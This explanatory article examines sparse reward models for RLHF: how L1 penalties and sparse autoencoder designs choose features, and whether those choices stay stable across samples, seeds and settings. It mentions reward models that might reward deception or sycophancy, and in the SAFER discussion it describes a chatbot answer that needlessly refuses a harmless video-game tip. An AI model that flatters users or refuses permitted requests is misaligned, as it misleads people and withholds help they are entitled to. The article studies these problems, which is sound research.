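# Which Features a Sparse Reward Model Selects, and Whether the Selection Is Stable

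## Sparse reward models and the question of stable selection

Companies that build chatbots ask annotators to read a prompt and two answers to it, then mark the better answer. The two answers and the mark make up a preference pair. A developer uses tens of thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single number and is meant to score the answer people prefer higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whatever the reward model has learned from the pairs, intended or not, therefore shapes the chatbot.

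Most reward models are large neural networks, so it is hard to tell why one gave an answer a particular score. According to *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, developers want to understand these scores so they can verify that the model rewards helpfulness and honesty, not deception or sycophancy. One approach is a sparse reward model, which computes the score from a small number of named features, such as "uses a bulleted list" or "refuses the request". People read the list as an account of what the annotators value. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten plain-language concepts account for much of the preference signal across six widely studied datasets.

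Reading the list that way assumes it would be much the same if someone repeated the process with new comparisons, different annotators or another seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). Good predictions don't show whether the list would stay the same.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$ and takes the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ to be $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as $e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of item $i$ then leaves a formula in the score difference alone:

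$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. In the example, this loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.17 if not. Each answer has a single score for all annotators, so the model treats disagreement between annotators with opposite tastes as noise.

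The last step of a standard reward model is linear; *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for taking such models apart, describes it as a single linear function of the network's internal state. Write $\phi_j(A)$ for the value of feature $j$ on answer $A$ and $w_j$ for its coefficient. The score is $r(A)=\sum_j w_j\phi_j(A)$, and subtracting the score of answer $B$ gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big[\phi_j(A)-\phi_j(B)\big]\Big)=\sigma(w\cdot d).$$

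This is logistic regression without an intercept. Each pair is one row of data, and the predictors are the differences $d$ between the two answers' feature vectors.

A reward model might score answers on three features: whether the answer has a bulleted list (coefficient 0.5), whether it is a refusal (−1.5) and its length in hundreds of words (0.2). Answer A has a list and 300 words. Answer B is a 100-word refusal. The feature differences, A minus B, are 1, −1 and 2, so the score gap is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.4, and the predicted chance that people prefer A is 92%.

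Features that the two answers share equally cancel in the subtraction. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't reveal a coefficient for politeness, however many there are. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates "measurable preferences", the features that vary within pairs, from "expressed preferences", the features that predict the label. An audit can cover only features that vary within the dataset's pairs.

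### Few coefficients or few active latents

With thousands of features an ordinary fit gives nearly all of them some coefficient. The L1 penalty, or lasso, adds a charge for every unit of coefficient:

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log\sigma(w\cdot d_i)+\beta\sum_j|w_j|,$$

with each $d_i$ taken as chosen answer minus rejected answer. What it makes sparse is the coefficient vector: many $w_j$ become exactly zero, and the features that keep a non-zero coefficient are the selected set. The analyst sets $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ generally leaves fewer features.

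*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) applied this penalty to the last layer of a small language model, which has 2,048 inputs. The penalised fit beat the unpenalised one by at least 3% in accuracy. It kept about 4.5% of the weights (roughly 92 inputs) with 800 pairs and about 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200 pairs. In theory, $\beta$ should shrink as data accumulate, and the paper halved it when the data quadrupled. The selected set grew by two thirds, although the pairs came from the same dataset.

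Those 2,048 inputs have no names, though. They are coordinates of a network's internal state, and a single coordinate usually mixes several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites such a vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Each unit of it, with its direction and its activation, is a latent. In the TopK version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build into a reward model, the equations are

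$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\rm enc}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\rm dec}\,z+b,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, so only a sparse set of latents is active on any one input. Many older autoencoders achieve this by adding an L1 penalty on $z$ to the loss, which probably helps explain why people conflate the two kinds of sparsity. The autoencoder loss contains no preference labels. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) raises the objection that features learned separately from the reward objective need not be relevant to preferences.

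A reward model can have sparse coefficients, meaning that few inputs carry weight in the model as a whole, or sparse activations, meaning that few inputs are active on a given answer. Either can occur without the other. In the penalised fit of Yao and colleagues, about 92 inputs carry weight, but the internal states are dense, so practically all 92 contribute to every score. In the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, only about 0.3% of the latents can be active on a given answer, but the final layer has a weight for every latent in the dictionary and no L1 penalty to remove any. Movva and colleagues keep both numbers small, with 32 latents in total and an average of four active per pair.

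An auditor has to know whether a phrase like "only four features matter" refers to one pair or to the whole dataset. Four active latents may explain the model's prediction for one pair, while the next pair may involve four others. The list that people read as a summary of human values is the one for the whole dataset.

### What can differ between two honest runs

Two careful analysts who study what the same population rewards can still get different results if they sample different comparisons, hire different annotators, use different random seeds, or make different choices where several are defensible.

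The sample matters because the reward model is fitted only to the pairs in it. A similar problem arises with circuits, the sub-networks that researchers identify as producing some behaviour of a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits discovered in the same model from resampled data can overlap very little.

Annotators can disagree about whether a feature is good or bad, as well as about how much it matters. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, whereas annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset prefer answers that deflect unethical requests. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so differences between the annotators may not fully explain the contrast.

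The seed's effect depends on the method. An L1-penalised logistic regression on fixed features is a convex problem, so its solver reaches essentially the same solution from any starting point, and the seed matters mainly through how the analyst splits the data. Neural networks, including autoencoders, have no such guarantee. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often made predictions disagree more than changing the order of the data did, and on tabular data it generally gave the least overlap between the features that different networks relied on most.

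The selection also depends on the analyst's choices of penalty strength, dictionary size, the embedding model that turns text into vectors, and the base language model. Movva and colleagues call dictionary size "a judgment call". On one dataset, 32 latents gave them 24 distinct features, and 128 latents gave 72. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open language models, ranked words about agency and communion differently after training on the same preference data. More preference data reduced the gap, but the base model could still have a substantial effect even with very large amounts.

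A stability test that varies only the seed can miss much of the disagreement between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on a small language model under 15,840 combinations of published settings and translated the circuits into statements of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Of the runs that yielded a statement, two picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this to 59.4%, while fixing the seed, which determined the prompts sampled, lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The study covers one model and one task, and it examines circuits instead of reward features, so the percentages do not carry over to sparse reward models. Stability tests of those models should probably still vary the analysis settings as well as the seed.

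### Stable in what respect

"The model is stable" can refer to its predictions, the features it selects, the signs and sizes of its coefficients, or the verbal labels on its features. One of these can be stable while another is not.

Different features can predict preferences equally well, as an invented example shows. In each of 100 pairs, exactly one answer uses a bulleted list and exactly one runs past 200 words. In 90 pairs the same answer does both, and annotators choose it 72 times. In the other 10 the short answer has the list, and annotators choose it five times and the long answer five times.

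| | Pairs | List answer wins | Long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and length in the same answer | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| List in the short answer | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct predictions | 100 | 77 | 77 |

A model that uses only the list and a model that uses only length each get 77 pairs right, with the same coefficient (1.21, the logarithm of 77/23) and the same average loss (0.54). An analyst would report that people value structure if given the list model, or thoroughness if given the length model. A model with both features fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.52, and gives each a coefficient of 0.69, so the size of a coefficient also depends on what else is in the model. With an L1 penalty, changing two pairs can change which feature is selected. At $\beta=0.2$, the fit keeps only the list if the 10 odd pairs split six to four in the list's favour, and only length if they split four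 to six.

The list model and the length model score opposite answers higher in those 10 pairs. Apicella and colleagues call the share of cases on which equally good models disagree "ambiguity", and here it is 10%. In the other 90 pairs, both models score the same answer higher but use different features to do so, and comparing their predictions cannot reveal this. The difference matters once a developer trains a chatbot against one of the models, because the length model rewards long answers without lists and the list model does not.

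The same happens with real data. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using an L2 penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. One gene, HMGCS2, ranked among the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. Sparse autoencoders can also perform similarly while learning different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but in one configuration only 2% of the latents had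 a strict match in the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

For selected sets there is a simple summary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines agreement across $R$ runs as the average similarity over all pairs of runs,

$$\frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Align}(\mathcal F_i,\mathcal F_j),$$

where $\mathcal F_i$ is the set of features from run $i$. A common choice for Align is the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs select lists, length and refusal, and a third selects lists, length and hedging, the three comparisons give 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.67. This measure ignores signs: two runs that select refusal, one as a merit and one as a fault, count as agreeing on it.

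Labeling the latents introduces another source of chance. Movva and colleagues had a language model write five candidate descriptions of each latent from different example pairs, and kept the one that best predicted the latent's activation on other pairs. The average correlation was 0.33. The same latent could easily get a different label on a second attempt, and two rather different latents could get the same label.

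It also matters why the selected features change. In the invented example, another 1,000 pairs from the same source would include about 100 in which the answer with a list is the shorter one, probably enough to separate the effects of lists and length. If every long answer had a list and no short answer did, no number of pairs would separate them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that much interpretability research has this problem, because many explanations fit equally well and the choice of dataset, optimiser and settings determines which one the researcher finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* notes that observed instability does not prove non-identifiability, since some of it may be sampling noise that more data would remove.

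### What an auditor wants to be able to say

The sentence an auditor would like to write is "this model rewards X because people value X". With bulleted lists as X, it contains at least six claims:

1. The label fits the feature. The latent named "uses a bulleted list" is active when there is a list and silent otherwise.
2. The model rewards it. Adding a list to an answer, and changing nothing else, raises the score.
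3. The selection repeats. Other samples, annotators, seeds and defensible settings select lists again, with the same sign.
4. Annotators' choices go with it, after allowing for the other differences between the answers.
5. Annotators chose those answers on account of the list.
6. Their choice reflects something they value, and not an accident of the prompts they saw.

Each claim needs its own check, because one can fail while another holds. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) edited answers to change one feature at a time and compared how people and reward models reacted. The models often gave a feature more weight than people did, so claim 2 can hold where claim 5 is weak. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that their features cause anyone's preference. In one of their datasets, answers that stress environmental sustainability win 34 percentage points less often, yet three quarters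 of the annotators place themselves at the centre or left of politics. Judging by the examples, these answers more likely lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts than because the annotators disliked it. The same coefficient could appear in every rerun and still be weak evidence of what the annotators think of the environment.

If claim 3 fails, claim 2 can still hold, since this particular model may really reward lists. But we can no longer draw that conclusion about the people from the model, because another model that fits the same people equally well would have rewarded something else.

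The share of runs that must agree is partly a matter of convention. Mahale assumes that an audit requires two auditors to reach the same conclusion, so he would accept an explanation only if the most common statement accounts for a fixed share of all defensible runs. His loosest threshold was 80%, but the most common statement in his experiment reached 41.1%, and the second most common contradicted it. Applied to a reward model, that threshold would require at least 80 of 100 defensible fits to support the same statement about lists.

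## How sparse reward models choose features, and which ones they choose

An auditor can count how many fits select a feature, such as bulleted lists, only if each fit includes a step that selects or omits features. Published designs put this step in different places, and SARM, the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, has no such step because it gives every latent a weight. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks latents against the preference labels and keeps 256 of them. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches a finished reward model for latents that concern safety. WIMHF, a method from Movva and colleagues, describes the preference data directly, without a reward model. None of the four selects features with an L1 penalty on coefficients.

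As early as 2024, researchers looked for latents that affect reward by training autoencoders on six layers of an open preference model with about 7 billion parameters, using some 32,000 latents per layer. They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000, and used a linear approximation to estimate how much each latent changed the reward. Then they removed the 300 most promising latents one at a time to measure their actual effects. Latents for web addresses and repeated text lowered the reward, while latents for "No problem!" after a thank-you raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain answer about the capital of France also raised its score. Because the search covered only pairs with large reward gaps, it probably missed latents that matter when the rewards are close.

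### Selection by penalty

The plain L1 fit makes a good reference point because its rule for admitting a feature is short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry training as logistic regression on reward differences, and the penalty makes that regression choose. With every coefficient at zero, the model predicts 50% for each pair. The fit stays there as long as

$$\frac12\,\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_{ij}\Big|\le\beta\quad\text{for every feature }j,$$

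where $d_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in the chosen answer of pair $i$ minus its value in the rejected one. As the analyst lowers $\beta$, the first feature to enter is the one whose average differs most between chosen and rejected answers. In the invented example with 100 pairs, the answer with a list won 77 times and lost 23 times. Lists therefore have an average difference of 0.54 and can enter once $\beta$ falls below 0.27.

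Once a feature has entered the model, the calculation for the features still outside weights each pair by $1-\sigma(w\cdot d_i)$ instead of ½. This weight measures how far the current model is from predicting the pair. Suppose the 10 odd pairs split six to four in favour of lists and $\beta$ is 0.2. Length starts with a value of 0.26, which is above $\beta$, so it would enter if it were the only feature. Once lists are in, with a coefficient of 0.32, the value for length falls to 0.196, which is below $\beta$, so length stays out.

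The units of a feature also affect whether the model selects it. If the analyst measures length in words instead of hundreds of words, the differences in length become a hundred times larger, and the model selects length far more easily. Analysts usually rescale all features to a common spread before fitting the model.

Yao, He and Gastpar ran this kind of fit on unnamed inputs. An auditor could also run it on any set of named features, including the latents of the other designs.

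### Selection by ranking

Liu and colleagues start from autoencoders that other groups have trained and published for the Gemma and Llama models. They give the language model a prompt with one answer, take the internal state at the last token and note which latents are active. For each latent $j$ they compute

$$\mu^{w}_j-\mu^{l}_j,$$

the share of preferred answers on which it is active minus the share of rejected answers. They keep the 128 latents with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest.

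The ranking favours common latents over reliable ones. A latent that is active on 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones scores 0.20. A latent that is active on 2% of preferred answers and no rejected ones scores only 0.02, although every answer it is active on is a preferred one.

SparseRM's score for a latent is the average difference from the L1 rule, with the latent recoded as 1 when active and 0 when silent. SparseRM therefore ranks latents as an L1 fit does at its first step, before any feature has entered. It doesn't measure what a latent adds to the ones already chosen. If two latents respond to nearly the same thing, an L1 fit may drop one, while SparseRM keeps both as long as each scores high enough. Its list should therefore be less prone than an L1 fit's to swaps between similar latents, but its 256 latents may represent far fewer distinct properties.

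The ranking is less reliable near the cut-off. Liu and colleagues trained on about 1,000 pairs per task. For a latent that is active on 10% of preferred and 7% of rejected answers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, if activity on the two answers is independent. The true difference could easily be anywhere from half a point to five points. Latents ranked far above the cut-off of 128 would probably be selected again with a new sample, but many of those close to it might not be.

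After choosing the latents, SparseRM discards their activations. It takes the inner product of the full internal state with each of the 256 latents' directions, and these numbers are hardly ever zero. A latent described as "joking" can be inactive on an answer while its direction still contributes to the score. A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units then turns the 256 numbers into a reward. The same direction can raise the reward in one context and lower it in another, so no feature has a single coefficient. The only sign an auditor can compare across runs is the side of the ranking a latent came from.

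Shi and colleagues also contrast chosen with rejected answers, but they look for one kind of feature. They first trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. Next they trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the reward model's internal states, using general web text and then the safety data. For each latent they add up the activation at the ends of sentences, over all chosen answers ($h^+$) and all rejected answers ($h^-$), and compute

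$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h^++h^-$ over all latents. It keeps very rare latents from getting extreme scores, and its size can change the ranking. For example, if $C$ is 100, a latent with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, and a rare one with totals of 20 and 0 scores 0.17. If $C$ is 10, they score 0.49 and 0.67, so the rare latent ranks higher. Shi and colleagues tried constants ten times smaller and ten times larger and compared how well the resulting scores worked for editing the training data. That comparison does not show how many latents changed.

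GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then reads examples for the top-ranked latents and rates each latent's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Only latents rated 5 are kept, and the final list has 32. On 500 randomly chosen latents, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

Shi and colleagues say the filter is meant to remove spurious patterns that separate chosen from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety. That suits their purpose, but an auditor would want to see those patterns. If the reward model favours long answers, the latent for length would fail the filter, and the list would still contain only safety features. The 32 latents therefore can't show how much of the reward depends on safety.

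*SteerRM* (2026) selects latents using artificial pairs of answers instead of human labels. It generates pairs that differ in format or style, finds the latents that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model scores answers. Because the analyst decides in advance which property to look for, new preference labels wouldn't change the choice of latents, but the method can't find a property that nobody thought to vary.

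### A weight for every latent

SARM is trained in two stages. In the first, Zhang and colleagues ran a Llama-3 model on web text and collected the internal state halfway through the network at the end of each sentence, where they expected more abstract content than at single words. A TopK autoencoder then learned a dictionary with 16 times as many latents as the state has coordinates, or 65,536 latents for the 8-billion-parameter model. At most 192 latents can be active on a given answer.

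In the second stage they removed the upper half of the language model and attached the autoencoder's encoder at the midpoint, with its parameters frozen. The score is a weighted sum of the latents at the answer's last token,

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{65{,}536} w_i z_i .$$

The weights $w_i$ were trained on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The layers of the language model below the encoder were also trained.

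This procedure never removes a latent from the model, so thousands may contribute over a whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues made the first selection a reader sees when they picked ten latents to print as examples.

Training the lower layers makes latents harder to interpret. The frozen encoder learned its directions from the original language model, but the layers that feed it keep changing during reward training. A latent that responded to apologies at the start might respond to refusals at the end. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by describing the latents after reward training. But in a second reward model, trained on other comparisons with the same frozen encoder, latent 60,427 could respond to something else. Matching latents by number across the two models therefore isn't safe, even though they share an encoder.

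The weights may also depend on their starting values. With 80,000 pairs, batches of 512 and three passes through the data, training takes about 470 steps, and the learning rate was 0.000004. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so if Zhang and colleagues used it for this stage, as they did for the autoencoder, a typical weight could move by about 0.002 in total. All ten printed weights are smaller than 0.0009. If the weights started as small random numbers, as is common, a noticeable part of each could be left over from the seed. This would not be a concern if they started at zero, and training SARM twice on the same data would show which is the case.

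### A dictionary of 32 latents

Movva and colleagues make the dictionary so small that people can read all of it. An embedding model first turns each answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers. They then subtract answer B's vector from answer A's and train the autoencoder on the differences. A latent therefore represents a way two answers differ. Its activation is positive when A has more of the property and negative when B does. An ordinary autoencoder, which allows only positive activations, tended to learn each property twice, once for each direction.

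The training loss penalizes error in reconstructing the difference, first from the first eight latents alone and then from all 32 together. This encourages a mix of broad and specific features. A latent gets into the dictionary because answers often differ along it, whether or not annotators care about it.

A language model then describes each latent, and latents whose descriptions fail a statistical check drop out. Between 16 latents (on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF) and 31 (on Community Alignment) survive. Those that remain each get their own logistic regression,

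$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the latent's activation and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Movva and colleagues convert the result into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A has more of the property with pairs where B has more, at equal length.

The regression holds length constant but ignores the other latents. Two overlapping latents can therefore each get full credit for the same effect, as lists and length did in the invented example when each was modeled alone, so the effects can't be added up. Controlling for length is a choice, and Movva and colleagues note that length-like features appear among the preferences without that control.

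Because the steps differ, so does the damage that a new sample of comparisons could do:

| Design | How features drop out | Features that remain | What new comparisons can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L1 fit | Their coefficient becomes zero | Depends on $\beta$ | Which coefficients are zero, and the sizes of the others |
| SparseRM | They rank too low on both sides | 256 | The ranking and the small network |
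| SAFER | They rank too low or GPT-4o rates them below 5 | 32 | The reward model, the final dictionary and the ranking |
| SARM | They don't | All latents | The weights, and what the latents respond to |
| WIMHF | Their description fails the check | 16 to 31 | The dictionary, the descriptions and the effects |

SparseRM is the easiest of the autoencoder designs to check for stability, because the language model and the dictionary stay fixed. Latent 13,277 in one run is the same latent in another. With WIMHF, an auditor first has to match the latents in one run to those in the other. Movva and colleagues compared two seeds on one dataset by matching the latents' descriptions, and found similar descriptions.

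### The features on the lists

Features for harmful content turn up in the results of SARM, SAFER and WIMHF. They make up half of the ten latents that Zhang and colleagues print:

| SARM latent | Description | Weight × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 36785 | Guidance and support | +3.60 |
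| 57250 | Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.51 |
| 30565 | Instructions for committing illegal actions | −5.46 |
| 11941 | Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

The latents have the signs one would hope for, but their example texts are less distinct than their descriptions, so the list may not show that annotators value ethics and dislike crime. One sentence about reusable, modular code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The examples for "ethical considerations" and "guidance and support" include very similar invitations to ask further questions, so part of what SARM rewards as ethics may be a polite ending. All five negative latents concern offensive, harmful or illegal content, so they could also overlap considerably.

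A latent's importance depends on its weight times its activation, and on how often it is active, not on its weight alone. A latent with a weight of 0.0008 adds 0.008 to the score at an activation of 10 and nothing when it is inactive. The sum in SARM is exact because the weights apply directly to the latents. For ordinary reward models, *reward-lens* offers a similar formula that multiplies the model's final weight vector by a latent's direction, but does not yet apply it to real latents. It does test the same kind of linear attribution on whole components of two reward models, using one preference pair for each of three qualities. The calculated contributions did not predict which components changed the score most when replaced. Rank correlations between the calculated contribution and the measured change averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

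Intervening on a latent gives better evidence that it matters to the model. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of safety latent 3389 by five. The chosen answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety latent in SARM, the scores of safe answers also rose, while other scores barely changed. Both experiments support the claim that the model rewards the feature, but they don't show whether another training run would have learned it.

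The sign of a latent's score in SAFER can mislead. GPT-4o describes the top latent, number 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score is +0.59, so its total activation was at least 3.9 times as high on chosen answers as on rejected ones. The latent is probably active when an answer names the harm it is refusing to do, so the score needn't mean that annotators choosing for safety preferred harmful material. Latent 11702 is active on text about avoiding violence and showing respect, yet SAFER lists it among the negative features. In one of its examples, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a move in the video game *Dark Souls* because the move is not "safe or positive". This latent may well pick up needless refusals, which annotators have good reason to dislike.

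SparseRM's published list concerns the truth of statements. Liu and colleagues looked up the ten top latents for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with true and false answers, on Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of latents. They report that four of the ten relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct, and print these four:

- concluding or summarising statements
- negation or disagreement
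- joking, kidding, pranks and fooling
- wrong or untrue remarks

Only the last feature is clearly about correctness. Negation is common in answers that correct a misconception, so the negation feature might only reflect wording. These pairs also set a correct answer against an incorrect one, so even a perfectly stable list of features would describe how correct and incorrect answers differ in this benchmark, not what annotators like.

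WIMHF gives the broadest view because Movva and colleagues ran it on seven datasets and reported every latent that passed the description check. The table lists the two largest gains and losses in each dataset, in percentage points of win rate at equal length. Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so similar descriptions in two rows belong to different latents.

| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
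|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (+19); no lists or multiple options (+6) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions (+36); no emphasis on community ties (+20) | Prose instead of lists (−48); prose without an outline or template (−35) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral, non-profane tone (+14); no harmful advice (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
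| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44); substance on abortion (+11) | Answering only "yes" (−32); no substance on Israel–Palestine (−18) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31); long explanation or anecdote (+29) | Brief reply without substance (−12); detailed answer of several sentences (−10) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Essay-style answer (+10); definitive answer (+9) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34); advice on wrongdoing without getting caught (−30) |
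| Tulu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43); direct, relevant answer (+41) | Short, minimal answer (−34); bare yes/no or one-label answer (−21) |

People prefer direct answers and structured formatting in several datasets. Movva and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works, since earlier research had found the same preferences. Many of the other selected features reflect the answers people had to choose between. Fluency can make a 43-point difference only if a fair number of the answers in the dataset are not fluent. In Community Alignment, a single language model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, so pairs differ in topics such as community, sustainability and luxury. PRISM collected answers from 21 models, and its pairs differ in whether the model engages with the question at all.

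Several rows probably contain features that measure the same thing. On LMArena, refusing loses 31 points, noncommittal framing loses 21, and a generic one-sentence refusal, a third latent, loses another 8. Many answers must have two or all three of these properties. In Community Alignment, both large losses are for prose without visible structure. An L1 fit on the same latents might keep only one from each group, and its shorter list would make it seem that annotators care about fewer things.

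The Reddit row is odder, because a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raises the win rate by 29 points, while a detailed answer of several sentences with explanations lowers it by 10. LMArena has a milder case, in which both Markdown formatting with lists and the absence of lists have positive effects. The data need not be contradictory, since the two latents in each case respond to different sets of answers, and the short descriptions don't capture the difference. Someone who saw only one of the Reddit latents would draw the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only the other, and if a rerun lost one of them, it would look as if Reddit users' preferences had changed.

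A feature can also have a large effect but occur in few pairs. In PRISM, answering only "yes" has an effect of −32 points but occurs in 3% of pairs. Markdown formatting on LMArena has a smaller effect but occurs in 45%. Ranking features by effect size will give a different top five from ranking them by how many choices they could have influenced. The estimates for rare features will also generally be less certain.

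### How well the chosen features predict

Sparse reward models can match ordinary ones. RewardBench 2 tests reward models on factuality, safety, mathematics and other skills. On this benchmark, the version of SARM built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model built from a Llama of the same size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 acting as the judge. The two versions of SARM built from a smaller Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2.

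SARM's score depends only partly on its learned features. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of equal size, the score fell by about five points to 68.4, which was still higher than the scores of two published 8-billion-parameter models in the comparison. The lower layers can learn to produce activations that the later weights can use.

SparseRM leaves the language model untouched, and there the gap is smaller still. Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent:

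| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Latent activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Full internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Choosing the directions by rank adds 1.4 to 2.9 points over choosing them at random. A few hundred numbers taken from almost any directions seem to preserve most of the internal state's information about these labels. If random directions reach 93% on SafeRLHF, then the selected latents' 94.4% is weak evidence that those 256 are the ones that matter, and a different 256 might do just as well.

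The autoencoder's dictionary size and number of active latents matter even less. With the smaller Llama, Zhang and colleagues varied SARM's dictionary between roughly 25,000 and 98,000 latents, and the RewardBench 2 score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. Varying the number of active latents from 48 to 240 kept it between 62.0 and 62.9. They call this robustness, which is fair for the score, but it also means the score gives no reason to prefer one dictionary to another, even though a reader might get quite different lists of features from them. Only the layer made a large difference. The score was 36.2 with the autoencoder at layer 7 and 62.5 at layer 14, and it changed little at later layers.

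Movva and colleagues use AUC to measure how well a model predicts which answer wins. AUC is the chance that the model gives answer A a higher predicted probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost, and guessing gives 0.5. They compare a regression on all the latents against a regression on the full embeddings and against a reward model they trained from a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

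| Dataset | Latents | Embeddings | Reward model | Latents' share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The last column averages 67%, the share of a black-box reward model's signal that Movva and colleagues report their features recover. Measured against the embeddings, the average share is 84%. Little is therefore lost in reducing 1,536 unreadable numbers to 32 latents. More is lost earlier, when the embedding model turns each answer into a vector without using the prompt. On HH-RLHF, adding terms for how prompt and answer interact raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

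The average obscures large differences between datasets. On LMArena, the features predict choices almost as well as the reward model does, so the list is a reasonable summary of what is predictable there. On HH-RLHF, the features do little better than chance, and 70% of the reward model's gain comes from something not on the list. These annotators may dislike uncertainty, but a model trained on their choices will mostly have learned other things.

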